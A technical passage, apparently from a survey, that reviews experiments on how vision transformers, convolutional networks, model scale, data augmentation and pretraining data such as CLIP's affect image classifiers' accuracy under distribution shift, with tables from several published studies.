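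A vision transformer does compare them. It typically cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and represents each patch as a list of numbers. From each list it computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that patch i gives to patch j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here d is the length of the queries and keys, and the sum runs over all patches, so the weights for each patch add up to 1. The new representation of patch i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j a_ij v_j. With two patches and scores of 2 and 0 before the exponential, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12.

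For a layer with 256 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, squeeze-and-excitation computes 256 weights and CBAM computes 452. Transformer self-attention computes 38,416 weights for the same grid, one for each ordered pair of positions, and usually does so several times in parallel. We therefore can't infer whether vision transformers are robust from the two modules' poor results on renditions.

### Convolutional networks and transformers with the same training

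Early studies favoured transformers but often compared a large transformer with a small convolutional network trained with a different recipe. To make the comparison fair, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet alone. They tested both on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, a synthetic shift that replaces the textures in photographs but keeps the shapes.

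| Network | Parameters | Passes through the data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 25 million | 100 | 76.9 | 3.2 | 57.9 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 25 million | 100 | 76.3 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 25 million | 100 | 75.7 | 6.3 | 52.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 100 | 76.8 | 12.2 | 48.0 | 13.0 |
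| ResNet-101, DeiT-S recipe | 45 million | 300 | 80.2 | 17.6 | 45.8 | 11.9 |
| DeiT-S | 22 million | 300 | 79.9 | 19.2 | 42.8 | 15.1 |

The transformer DeiT-S does better than the convolutional network on all three shifted sets, even when both have the same training data, the same training recipe and almost equal ID accuracy.

The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that the recipe has larger effects than the subtle ones they describe. The best recipe for the ResNet-50 kept its usual optimiser, lowered the learning rate more gradually, and added two kinds of augmentation, RandAugment and MixUp (which blends pairs of training pictures). It closed more than half of the difference between the ResNet-50 and DeiT-S on ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet, and a third of it on ImageNet-A. With this recipe, the ResNet's ID accuracy was 1.1 points below that of DeiT-S, which probably accounts for part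 of the remaining difference. ImageNet-A is also a poor test for this comparison, because its makers used a ResNet-50 to filter the pictures.

To test whether the architecture was responsible, they trained a ResNet-50 to imitate the outputs of DeiT-S. The student matched its teacher on ordinary images (76.7% against 76.8%) but had a higher mean corruption error (54.2 against 48.0). They also joined the front of a ResNet-18 to a small transformer. This hybrid, with about 21 million parameters, beat a ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. They took these results as evidence that self-attention-like architectures are the key to robustness.

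These experiments can't separate the effect of self-attention from the effects of a transformer's other features. Transformers also differ from ResNets in how they take in the picture and in their activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers. In the same paper, the difference in activation functions explained another apparent advantage of transformers. After adversarial training, the ResNet-50 resisted a strong set of attacks on 26.4% of pictures and DeiT-S on 35.5%. With DeiT-S's activation function, the ResNet also reached 35.5%.

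### Transformer parts without self-attention

Two of the same researchers reached a different conclusion a year later. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, borrowed three features of transformers for convolutional networks and left out self-attention:

- The first layer cuts the picture into separate 16 × 16 patches, where a ResNet would use overlapping windows.
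- The filters cover 11 × 11 positions (7 × 7 in one design) instead of 3 × 3, so that each layer sees more of the picture.
- Each block has one activation layer and one normalisation layer instead of three of each.

They trained the networks on ImageNet with the standard 300-epoch DeiT recipe. They matched the main networks to DeiT-S in computation, about 4.6 billion operations per image, rather than parameter count. The table covers one of their four designs, a modernised ResNet that filters each channel separately.

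| Network | ImageNet (%) | Stylized-ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.4 | 9.9 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 16.2 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Modernised ResNet | 79.6 | 12.1 | 49.0 | 42.5 | 29.5 |
| with 16 × 16 patches | 78.0 | 16.2 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 30.6 |
| with all three changes | 79.9 | 19.3 | 41.6 | 46.0 | 32.8 |

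With all three changes, this network matches DeiT-S to within 0.1 points in ID accuracy and does better on all four shifted sets. The other three designs, with ID accuracies of 79.0% to 79.4%, also beat DeiT-S on all four. The transformer's advantage disappears when a convolutional network has these other features, so self-attention is not necessary for this level of robustness.

Wang and colleagues describe the unmodified designs as significantly less robust than DeiT-S, but this is true only on the two synthetic shifts, Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-C. On the two natural shifts, all four designs match or beat DeiT-S on sketches, and three do so on renditions. The same happens with larger networks. ResNet-200 and the larger transformer DeiT-B have nearly equal ID accuracy (81.7% and 81.8%), and ResNet-200 is ahead by 0.4 points on renditions and 2.5 on sketches.

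The effect of the patches is the most important result for the wider dispute. Cutting the image into 16 × 16 patches lowered every design's ID accuracy by 1.2 to 2.1 points but improved its performance on all four shifted sets. ID accuracy alone would predict a loss in each of these 16 comparisons. The change therefore improved both effective and relative robustness, on natural and synthetic shifts, without extra data.

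The researchers compared patch sizes, filter sizes and layer positions on the same shifted test sets as in the final comparison. The chosen combinations may fit those sets unusually well, so the margins over DeiT-S are probably somewhat too large. This matters less for the patches, whose effect was in the same direction in every design.

### Pretrained networks at their best

Matching training recipes can be unfair, since a recipe that suits one network may work poorly for another. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, therefore kept the recipe that each network's makers had chosen. They compared published networks from four families, all pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet. BiT networks are enlarged ResNets, and ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design that borrows heavily from transformers. ViT is the original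 vision transformer, and Swin is a transformer that compares patches only within small windows that shift from layer to layer.

The networks below have similar ID accuracies when each receives pictures resized and cropped in the way recommended for it:

| Network | Type | Parameters | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
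| BiT-R152x2 | Convolutional | 232 million | 84.2 | 73.5 | 53.0 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 million | 84.3 | 74.2 | 46.4 | 61.8 | 46.2 |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 936 million | 84.5 | 74.4 | 58.5 | 54.1 | 41.2 |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 87 million | 84.8 | 75.1 | 49.9 | 59.8 | 45.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88 million | 85.5 | 75.4 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 48.6 |

On ImageNetV2, the five networks rank exactly as they do on ImageNet. On renditions and sketches, the BiT networks fall well behind the others, even though BiT-R152x2 and ViT-L/16 differ by less than 0.2 points in ID accuracy. ConvNeXt-B also lacks self-attention, yet it is the best of the five on both sets, so the gap does not separate convolutional networks from those with self-attention. The gap could come from the newer networks' recipes, their other design features or both.

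Neither ConvNeXt nor Swin is clearly better when the networks have similar sizes and the same pretraining data. ConvNeXt-L (196 million parameters) and Swin-L (195 million) are within one point of each other on ImageNet and on all four shifted sets. Without ImageNet-21K pretraining, ConvNeXt-B is more accurate than Swin-B by 0.7 points on ImageNet and by 1.4 to 5.7 points on the shifted sets. Pinto and colleagues caution that the results without ImageNet-21K pretraining cover too few networks for a general conclusion.

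How images are resized and cropped can change such comparisons more than the architecture does. In their main experiments, Pinto and colleagues used the same standard procedure for every network, which gave BiT-R152x2 an ID accuracy of only 78.0%. This was level with ViT-B/16, a smaller transformer, but BiT-R152x2 was far more accurate on sketches (35.7% against 18.2%). Using the procedure recommended for BiT-R152x2 raised its ID accuracy by 6.2 points but its sketch accuracy by only 1.3. Its effective robustness on sketches therefore fell sharply, although its weights had not changed.

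Resolution especially affects accuracy on ImageNet-A. A ViT-L/16 fine-tuned on 384 × 384 pixel images scored 63.1% there instead of 46.4%, while its ID accuracy rose by 1.5 points and its sketch accuracy did not improve. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) had already found, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, that using the best test resolution often raises accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet significantly, without retraining. Comparing ImageNet-A results between networks that use different resolutions therefore gives weak evidence about architecture.

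Transformers are often said to rely less on superficial cues because self-attention lets them consider the whole image. Pinto and colleagues tested this by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object and training networks to tell two such pairings apart. Either half was enough to solve the task. Nearly every network stayed close to 100% accuracy when the photographs were randomised, but fell to about 50%, or chance, when the digits were. Both transformers and convolutional networks had learned the digit and ignored the object. ViT-L/16 used the photograph slightly, but still reached only 52.8% accuracy with randomised digits.

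On pictures whose texture comes from one class and shape from another, ViT-L/16 identified the shape most often, at 47.2%. Swin-B, which also uses self-attention, did so least often of all 13 networks, at 27.0%, compared with 30.6% for the convolutional ConvNeXt-B. Self-attention alone therefore does not make a network rely on shape.

### What larger models improve

The claim that larger models are more robust can mean that they have higher OOD accuracy, a smaller ID–OOD gap, or positive effective robustness. The evidence is strong for higher OOD accuracy, fairly strong for a smaller gap, and weak for positive effective robustness.

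Djolonga and colleagues tested how model size affects accuracy when the data is held fixed. They trained a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and has three times as many channels, on between 1.28 million and 13 million images from ImageNet-21K. They used five training lengths for each amount of data, then fine-tuned every network on ImageNet. The larger network could reduce classification error by 5% to 20% of the smaller network's error, and the benefit generally grew with more data and longer training. However, long training on only part of ImageNet-21K could give the larger network a higher error than the smaller one, probably because of overfitting.

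The published networks tested by Pinto and colleagues show the same pattern within each family. These results use the standard resizing and cropping for every network:

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Gap on ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | 25 million | 74.0 | 62.7 | 11.3 | 27.3 |
| BiT-R152x4 | 936 million | 78.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 35.1 |
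| ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 78.0 | 66.3 | 11.8 | 18.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 84.4 | 74.3 | 10.1 | 46.0 |
| Swin-B | 87 million | 84.7 | 74.7 | 10.0 | 45.1 |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 85.8 | 76.7 | 9.2 | 48.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 million | 85.5 | 75.4 | 10.1 | 48.6 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 348 million | 86.6 | 77.2 | 9.4 | 52.7 |

In every family, the larger network has higher accuracy on both shifted sets and a smaller gap. But parameter count is a poor guide when comparing networks from different families. ConvNeXt-B outperforms BiT-R152x4 on every test in the table despite having less than a tenth as many parameters.

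Higher ID accuracy alone can shrink the gap, as it does on renditions. It can also explain the finding by Djolonga and colleagues that scale improves OOD performance "disproportionately" while barely improving ImageNet accuracy, since a network that stays exactly on a steep baseline gains more OOD accuracy than ID accuracy.

They also built a synthetic test set, SI-SCORE, by pasting 614 cut-out objects onto 867 backgrounds and varying each object's size, position and rotation. To measure how even a network's accuracy was across these conditions, they divided its accuracy in each condition by its accuracy under favourable conditions. The larger network's accuracy was more even, which they interpret as greater robustness. This ratio tends to rise as a classifier improves in general, so the result does not establish effective robustness either.

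A better test is whether larger networks depart from the relationship between ID accuracy and mCE found in smaller ones. In the 300-pass experiments by Bai and colleagues, three ResNets of increasing depth had ID accuracies of 78.1%, 80.2% and 82.1% and mCEs of 50.3, 45.8 and 40.8. Interpolating between them gives an expected mCE of 46.4 at the ID accuracy of DeiT-S and 41.6 at that of DeiT-B. The two transformers had mCEs of 42.8 and 38.0, each 3.6 points lower than expected for a ResNet of equal ID accuracy. DeiT-B is about four times as large as DeiT-S, but its advantage over the ResNets is no greater. On ImageNet-C, then, changing the architecture reduced mCE at a given ID accuracy, while making the transformer larger reduced mCE only by about as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted.

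In the BiT family, size appears to improve robustness beyond what in-distribution accuracy predicts, but most of this benefit may come from how the images were prepared. With the recommended resizing and cropping, a logit line through BiT-R50x1 and BiT-R50x3 predicts 35.3% accuracy on sketches for BiT-R152x4, the largest network. It scored 41.2%, which is 5.9 points higher. With the same procedure for all three networks, the excess shrinks to 1.2 points, and BiT-R101x1 falls below that line by about as much.

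Djolonga and colleagues also looked for patterns in robustness that ID accuracy doesn't explain. For 39 models, they predicted each robustness score from ImageNet accuracy and analyzed the errors. They found only one statistically significant pattern, in which models that beat the prediction on one test tended to beat it on others. This fits poorly with the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that robustness has several independent parts, although the analysis did not include renditions. The analysis also can't isolate the effect of model size, because the models differed in training data and method.

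*CNS-Bench* (2025), which controlled for ID accuracy directly, also found that parameter count did not explain the better OOD accuracy of larger DeiT3 transformers. DeiT3 dates from 2022, like the newest networks in the other comparisons, and none of the networks Pinto and colleagues tested reaches a billion parameters. These experiments therefore don't show whether size begins to add effective robustness in newer and much larger vision models. That is hard to test because such models usually also have more varied training data.

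## Experiments on data augmentation

Of the four methods, augmentation moved networks furthest from the baseline line. It produced large gains on simulated corruptions and renditions but almost none on French shopfronts. This pattern arises because every augmentation method alters training pictures and keeps their labels, so a network can fit the altered pictures only if it learns to ignore the alteration.

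### How the methods alter a picture

Adding noise is the simplest method. Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel. Like speckle noise, it hides fine detail, so the network has to rely on broader features. Style transfer uses a second network to repaint the image so that its textures no longer match the object, which should discourage the classifier from relying on them.

AugMix combines simple operations such as rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, describe the procedure as follows:

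1. Build three chains of one to three randomly chosen operations, each at a random strength.
2. Apply every chain to the original picture x, and average the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original, using another random weight m between 0 and 1.

x_augmix = m · x + (1 − m) · Σ wᵢ · chainᵢ(x)

A long chain of operations can make an image look unrealistic. Blending the results of several short chains with the original image adds variety while keeping the object visible.

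AugMix also changes the training objective. The network classifies the original and two AugMix versions of it, which gives three lists of class probabilities, p₀, p₁ and p₂. Training then minimises

L(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀; p₁; p₂)

The first term is the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original picture, whose label is y. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises the network for changing its answer when only the augmentation has changed. It is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions lie from their average. The divergence is zero when all three agree, and about 0.11 in a two-class task where the network gives "dog" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4.

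DeepAugment, from the 2020 study by Hendrycks and colleagues, distorts images by passing them through an image-to-image network after altering its weights or intermediate signals at random layers. The alterations include zeroing, negating and transposing. The study used two such networks, one built for image compression and one for increasing resolution, and trained the classifier on the original images together with the distorted copies from both. DeepAugment does not target a single kind of image change, but its distortions often change textures.

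The CIFAR-10 experiments in the AugMix paper show clearly that networks with the same ID accuracy can differ in robustness. CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. All the results below are for a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with extra channels:

| Training | CIFAR-10 error (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.2 | 26.9 |
| Cutout (hides part of the picture) | 4.4 | 26.8 |
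| CutMix (pastes in part of another picture) | 4.6 | 27.1 |
| AutoAugment (a learned mixture of operations) | 4.8 | 23.9 |
| MixUp (blends two pictures) | 4.9 | 22.3 |
| AugMix | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Adversarial training | 17.1 | 26.2 |

MixUp and AugMix have the same error on clean images, but AugMix has half the error on corrupted ones. Cutout has the lowest error on clean images but barely changes the error on corrupted ones. With another architecture, AugMix raises the error on clean images from 6.1% to 6.5% but cuts the error on corrupted ones from 30.8% to 15.0%.

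Most of AugMix's benefit comes from varied operations. A single random chain of these operations lowered the Wide ResNet's corruption error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%.

### The texture explanation

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch et al., 2018) tests which cues networks use with images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant" for this image, and none of its top three guesses was a cat. People tended to go by shape, and the same architecture learned a shape-based representation when trained on Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted by style transfer.

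Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) used image classifiers' bias towards texture to explain why data augmentation helped on artistic renditions of objects but hardly at all on photos of French shopfronts.

However, a preference for shape does not fully account for accuracy on renditions. In the comparison by Pinto and colleagues, Swin-B classified images by shape rather than texture least often of the 13 networks and ViT-L/16 did so most often, yet their accuracies on ImageNet-R differed by only 2 points. A network can therefore do fairly well on renditions even if it relies more on texture when the two cues conflict. Both networks were trained on ImageNet-21K, though, so the texture explanation could still hold for networks trained on ImageNet alone.

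### The frequency explanation

A Fourier transform splits an image into waves. Low-frequency waves describe broad areas of light and colour, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes et al., 2019) proposes that an augmentation makes a network more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others because it changes which frequencies the network uses.

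"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" showed that both low and high frequencies help with classification. Networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures containing only high frequencies reached 50% accuracy, even though people could barely see anything in them. A network that relies on such detail can do well on ordinary test pictures and fail when noise covers the detail.

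To find out where a network is sensitive, they added one wave at a time to the test pictures, always at the same strength, and recorded the error for each frequency. A standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. Simulated fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low frequencies, so the explanation predicts that both methods should do badly there. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 agree:

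| Test pictures | Standard (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Adversarial training (%) | AutoAugment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |

Training with Gaussian noise lowered ID accuracy by 2.6 points, raised accuracy on shot noise by 24.6 points and lowered accuracy on fog by 18.1 points. The change in ID accuracy cannot explain both a large gain and a large loss in the same network. Any single score for corruption robustness therefore depends on the mix of corruptions in the test.

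The measured benefit of augmentation also depends on how researchers average results across corruptions. Noise training raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered mean corruption error (mCE) only from 100, the standard network's score, to 98. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 3.7 points but worsened mCE to 108. The two measures differ because mCE divides the error on each corruption by the standard network's error. Noise training increased error on fog from 10.0% to 28.1%, so fog's contribution to mCE nearly tripled.

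Yin and colleagues also found a case that their explanation does not cover. They trained a network on random noise with the same strength at each frequency as simulated fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but less robust to fog, with accuracy in the densest fog falling from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly easily but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the content of natural pictures.

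In another experiment, networks trained on all the available corruptions except one were tested on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 90.2% on impulse noise and from 72.7% to 94.5% on Gaussian blur. It rose by less than a point on fog and fell by about a point on brightness, although the standard network already scored at least 90% on both. The large gains occurred where the training set still contained similar corruptions, such as other kinds of noise or blur.

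Of the four networks, the one trained with AutoAugment, whose designers tuned it for ordinary accuracy, had the best average. Yin and colleagues take this as support for using varied augmentations, though performance on pixelated images still got slightly worse. The fog and contrast results are exceptions to the general claim in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) that augmentation consistently improves corruption robustness. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that a network's frequency sensitivity depends on the dataset, training method and architecture.

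### Augmentation can change the line itself

Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022), in *Models Out of Line*, asked when ID accuracy stops predicting OOD accuracy. They trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with AugMix or with Gaussian noise, and pruned the networks by removing 50% to 95% of their weights in various ways. For each combination of architecture and augmentation, they fitted a probit line through the pruned networks. The table gives the R² of these lines, averaged over the three architectures:

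| Shift | No augmentation | AugMix | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (natural) | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| Defocus blur | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Pixelation | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Impulse noise | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

ID accuracy is a poor predictor of accuracy on images with Gaussian noise unless the networks have trained on such noise. Without augmentation, the average slope was negative (−1.11), meaning that networks with higher ID accuracy tended to do worse on noisy images. After training with noise, the slope was 0.88 and the fit was close. AugMix had a similar effect for images with defocus blur.

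Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that when the frequencies in the training data match those in the shifted data, OOD accuracy is higher and ID accuracy predicts it better. A likely reason is that a familiar corruption is hardly a distribution shift, so both tests measure much the same ability. Whether accuracies fall on a line then depends on the training data as well as the shift. The results are correlational, as the researchers stress, and R² can also be low because pruned versions of one network cover only a narrow range of accuracies.

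They also looked for a property that would predict OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy does. A picture can be described as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phase carries most of the structure, such as edges. They replaced the amplitudes of one test picture with those of another in 100 small steps, keeping the phases fixed, and recorded when the network first changed its answer. A network that changes its answer later depends less on the amplitudes.

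For 33 ImageNet networks, 28 of them standard and five from a leaderboard for corruption robustness, the two predictors compare as follows:

| Shifted test set | R² with ID accuracy | R² with steps before the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| ObjectNet | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.18 | 0.15 |

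ID accuracy is the better predictor on ordinary photographs from a new source, while the amplitude test is better when the shift changes surface appearance through noise, paint or pencil lines. This pattern agrees with the texture and frequency explanations, but the comparison includes only five networks designed for robustness, and those five may account for much of the difference. No measure in the study was the best predictor on every shift.

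### Do augmentations help mainly on similar corruptions?

Researchers normally remove the test corruptions from the training augmentations, so AugMix leaves out noise, blur, contrast and brightness. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) argues that this may not be enough, because different operations can produce similar images. For example, AugMix contains no blur, but overlaying shifted copies of an image produces an effect much like motion blur.

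They measured this similarity with a network trained on CIFAR-10 without special augmentation. For any alteration t, they computed how much it changes the network's internal features on average:

f(t) = average of [ features(t(x)) − features(x) ] over a sample of pictures x

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is the distance from the corruption's average f to the nearest f among 100,000 random samples of the augmentation. The measure uses the nearest sample rather than the average one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. When a network was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

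To test whether distance predicts error, they trained a network with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic AugMix operations. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so networks tended to make fewer errors when their augmentation was closer to the corruption. For brightness, however, the correlation was low. Including horizontal shifts reduced the distance to motion blur, and including solarisation, which produces bright pixels, reduced the distance to impulse noise. Motion blur and impulse noise are among the three corruptions on which AugMix helps most in the AugMix paper's ImageNet-C results.

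If similarity explains much of the benefit, it should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C, with severities set so that a standard network would find them about equally hard. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentations performed. The resulting set is ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"). The table gives error rates for ResNet-50s, and the gains are reductions in error relative to the standard network:

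| Augmentation | ImageNet-C error (%) | C-bar error (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Style transfer | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

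Every method loses part of its benefit on C-bar compared with ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth, while AugMix, DeepAugment and their combination keep more than half. Five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation had errors between 3.4 points lower and 1.1 points higher on C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so C-bar is not simply harder.

Even the remaining gains come partly from a few corruptions. Without two of the ten corruptions (a speckled noise and a checkerboard pattern), AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian performed almost the same as the standard network, and AugMix was only 3.1 points better. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered error by 31 points on one type of noise, but by only about 2 points on a corruption that covers the picture in dark sparkles.

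These comparisons do not yet control for ID accuracy. AugMix lowered ordinary ImageNet error by 1.5 points in its original experiments, so its gain on C-bar may partly reflect higher ID accuracy. That cannot explain the 9.4-point gain of DeepAugment with AugMix on unfamiliar corruptions, because this network makes slightly more errors on ordinary images than a plain ResNet-50. This result is the strongest evidence here that augmentation can improve robustness in ways that neither ID accuracy nor close resemblance to the test corruptions explains. Some caution is still necessary, because Mintun and colleagues used the published network, which was trained with different settings from their own standard network.

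### From synthetic shifts to natural ones

Taori and colleagues asked whether networks with high effective robustness on synthetic shifts also have it on ImageNetV2. Across their non-standard models, the correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions (0.25 in their appendix) and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. In a linear fit, effective robustness on corruptions therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

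DeepAugment with AugMix gives a large ρ on corruptions and a gain of up to 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, but the ResNet-50 trained this way has a ρ near zero on ImageNetV2. Such a network weakens the correlation between corruptions and ImageNetV2 and strengthens the one between corruptions and ImageNet-R. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs with ordinary textures, so a network gains little there from relying less on texture. The values of ρ on ImageNetV2 also differ by only a few points, and variation between training runs can explain much of that spread.

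A high correlation between a synthetic test and natural shifts would not prove that the matching augmentation works. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under changed brightness or Gaussian blur correlated with the natural dataset shifts better than most synthetic tests did, but networks trained on those two corruptions had no substantial ρ on those shifts. Robustness to adversarial attacks correlated best with the video tests, in which neighbouring frames differ only slightly.

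Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two 2020 papers may have reached different conclusions because gains on a simulated corruption should carry over to natural shifts that look similar, but probably not to ones that look different. Real blur resembles simulated blur, and augmentation helped with both. In contrast, none of the augmentations in these studies resembles the change from American to French shop architecture. Mintun and colleagues did not test this explanation on natural shifts, so it is plausible but unconfirmed.

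A network can be more robust than its ID accuracy predicts because it copes better with unfamiliar changes or because its training included something like the test. Effective robustness does not separate these causes. For example, style transfer renders training images in the styles of artworks, and ImageNet-R contains paintings. The gain from style transfer on ImageNet-R could come from a weaker reliance on texture, from familiarity with painted surfaces, or from both.

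Either kind of gain refutes the claim that ID accuracy alone determines OOD accuracy. A developer who knows the shift in advance can reasonably prepare for it by training with augmentations that resemble it. If the shift is unknown, a high ρ on ImageNet-C is weaker evidence of robustness to it, especially when the augmentation resembles the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set.

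## Experiments on the data used for pretraining

Pretraining adds new images rather than altering existing ones, as augmentation does. In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, some networks trained on extra data had the highest effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2, but a network pretrained on 300 million JFT images had none. The amount of data can't explain this difference by itself, so later experiments tested what kind of data helps and whether the improvement counts as robustness.

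### More pictures of the same kind

Taori and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size by training networks on subsets of ImageNet. In one experiment, they kept between a half and a thirty-second of the pictures in every class (about 40,000 pictures at the low end). In another, they trained networks on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 classes and tested all of them on the same 125 classes. Networks trained on less data were less accurate, but on ImageNetV2 they stayed on the baseline line, so neither the number of pictures per class nor the number of classes changed ρ.

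The researchers give two reasons for caution. Random subsets of ImageNet all come from the same source, so the experiments can't simulate adding data from a new one. Extra data might also help only once a network is close to its maximum accuracy on the original distribution, and ImageNet may be too small for that. They suggest that differences in the variety or quality of labels could explain why the JFT network gained nothing, but they did not test this.

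### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2021, made the question more pressing. It is trained on captioned pictures and consists of two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Training raises the cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption (the cosine of the angle between their two lists, from −1 to 1) relative to the picture's similarity to other captions. This contrastive loss requires no class labels.

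To classify pictures, the user writes a short text, or prompt, for every class and takes the class whose text is most similar to the picture:

prediction(x) = the class c with the largest cos( image(x), text("a photo of a c") )

If a picture has a similarity of 0.31 to "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 to "a photo of a cat", CLIP predicts "dog". This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP was not trained on ImageNet's labelled pictures for the task. OpenAI also averaged the text embeddings of several differently worded prompts for each class.

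Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6. The gap between the two groups is much larger on renditions and sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, list the zero-shot accuracies of two CLIP models with the same small vision transformer architecture. One was trained on OpenAI's private data and the other on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web pictures.

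| Training data | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 63.4 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 42.3 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| LAION-400M | 62.9 | 55.1 | 73.5 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 21.6 |

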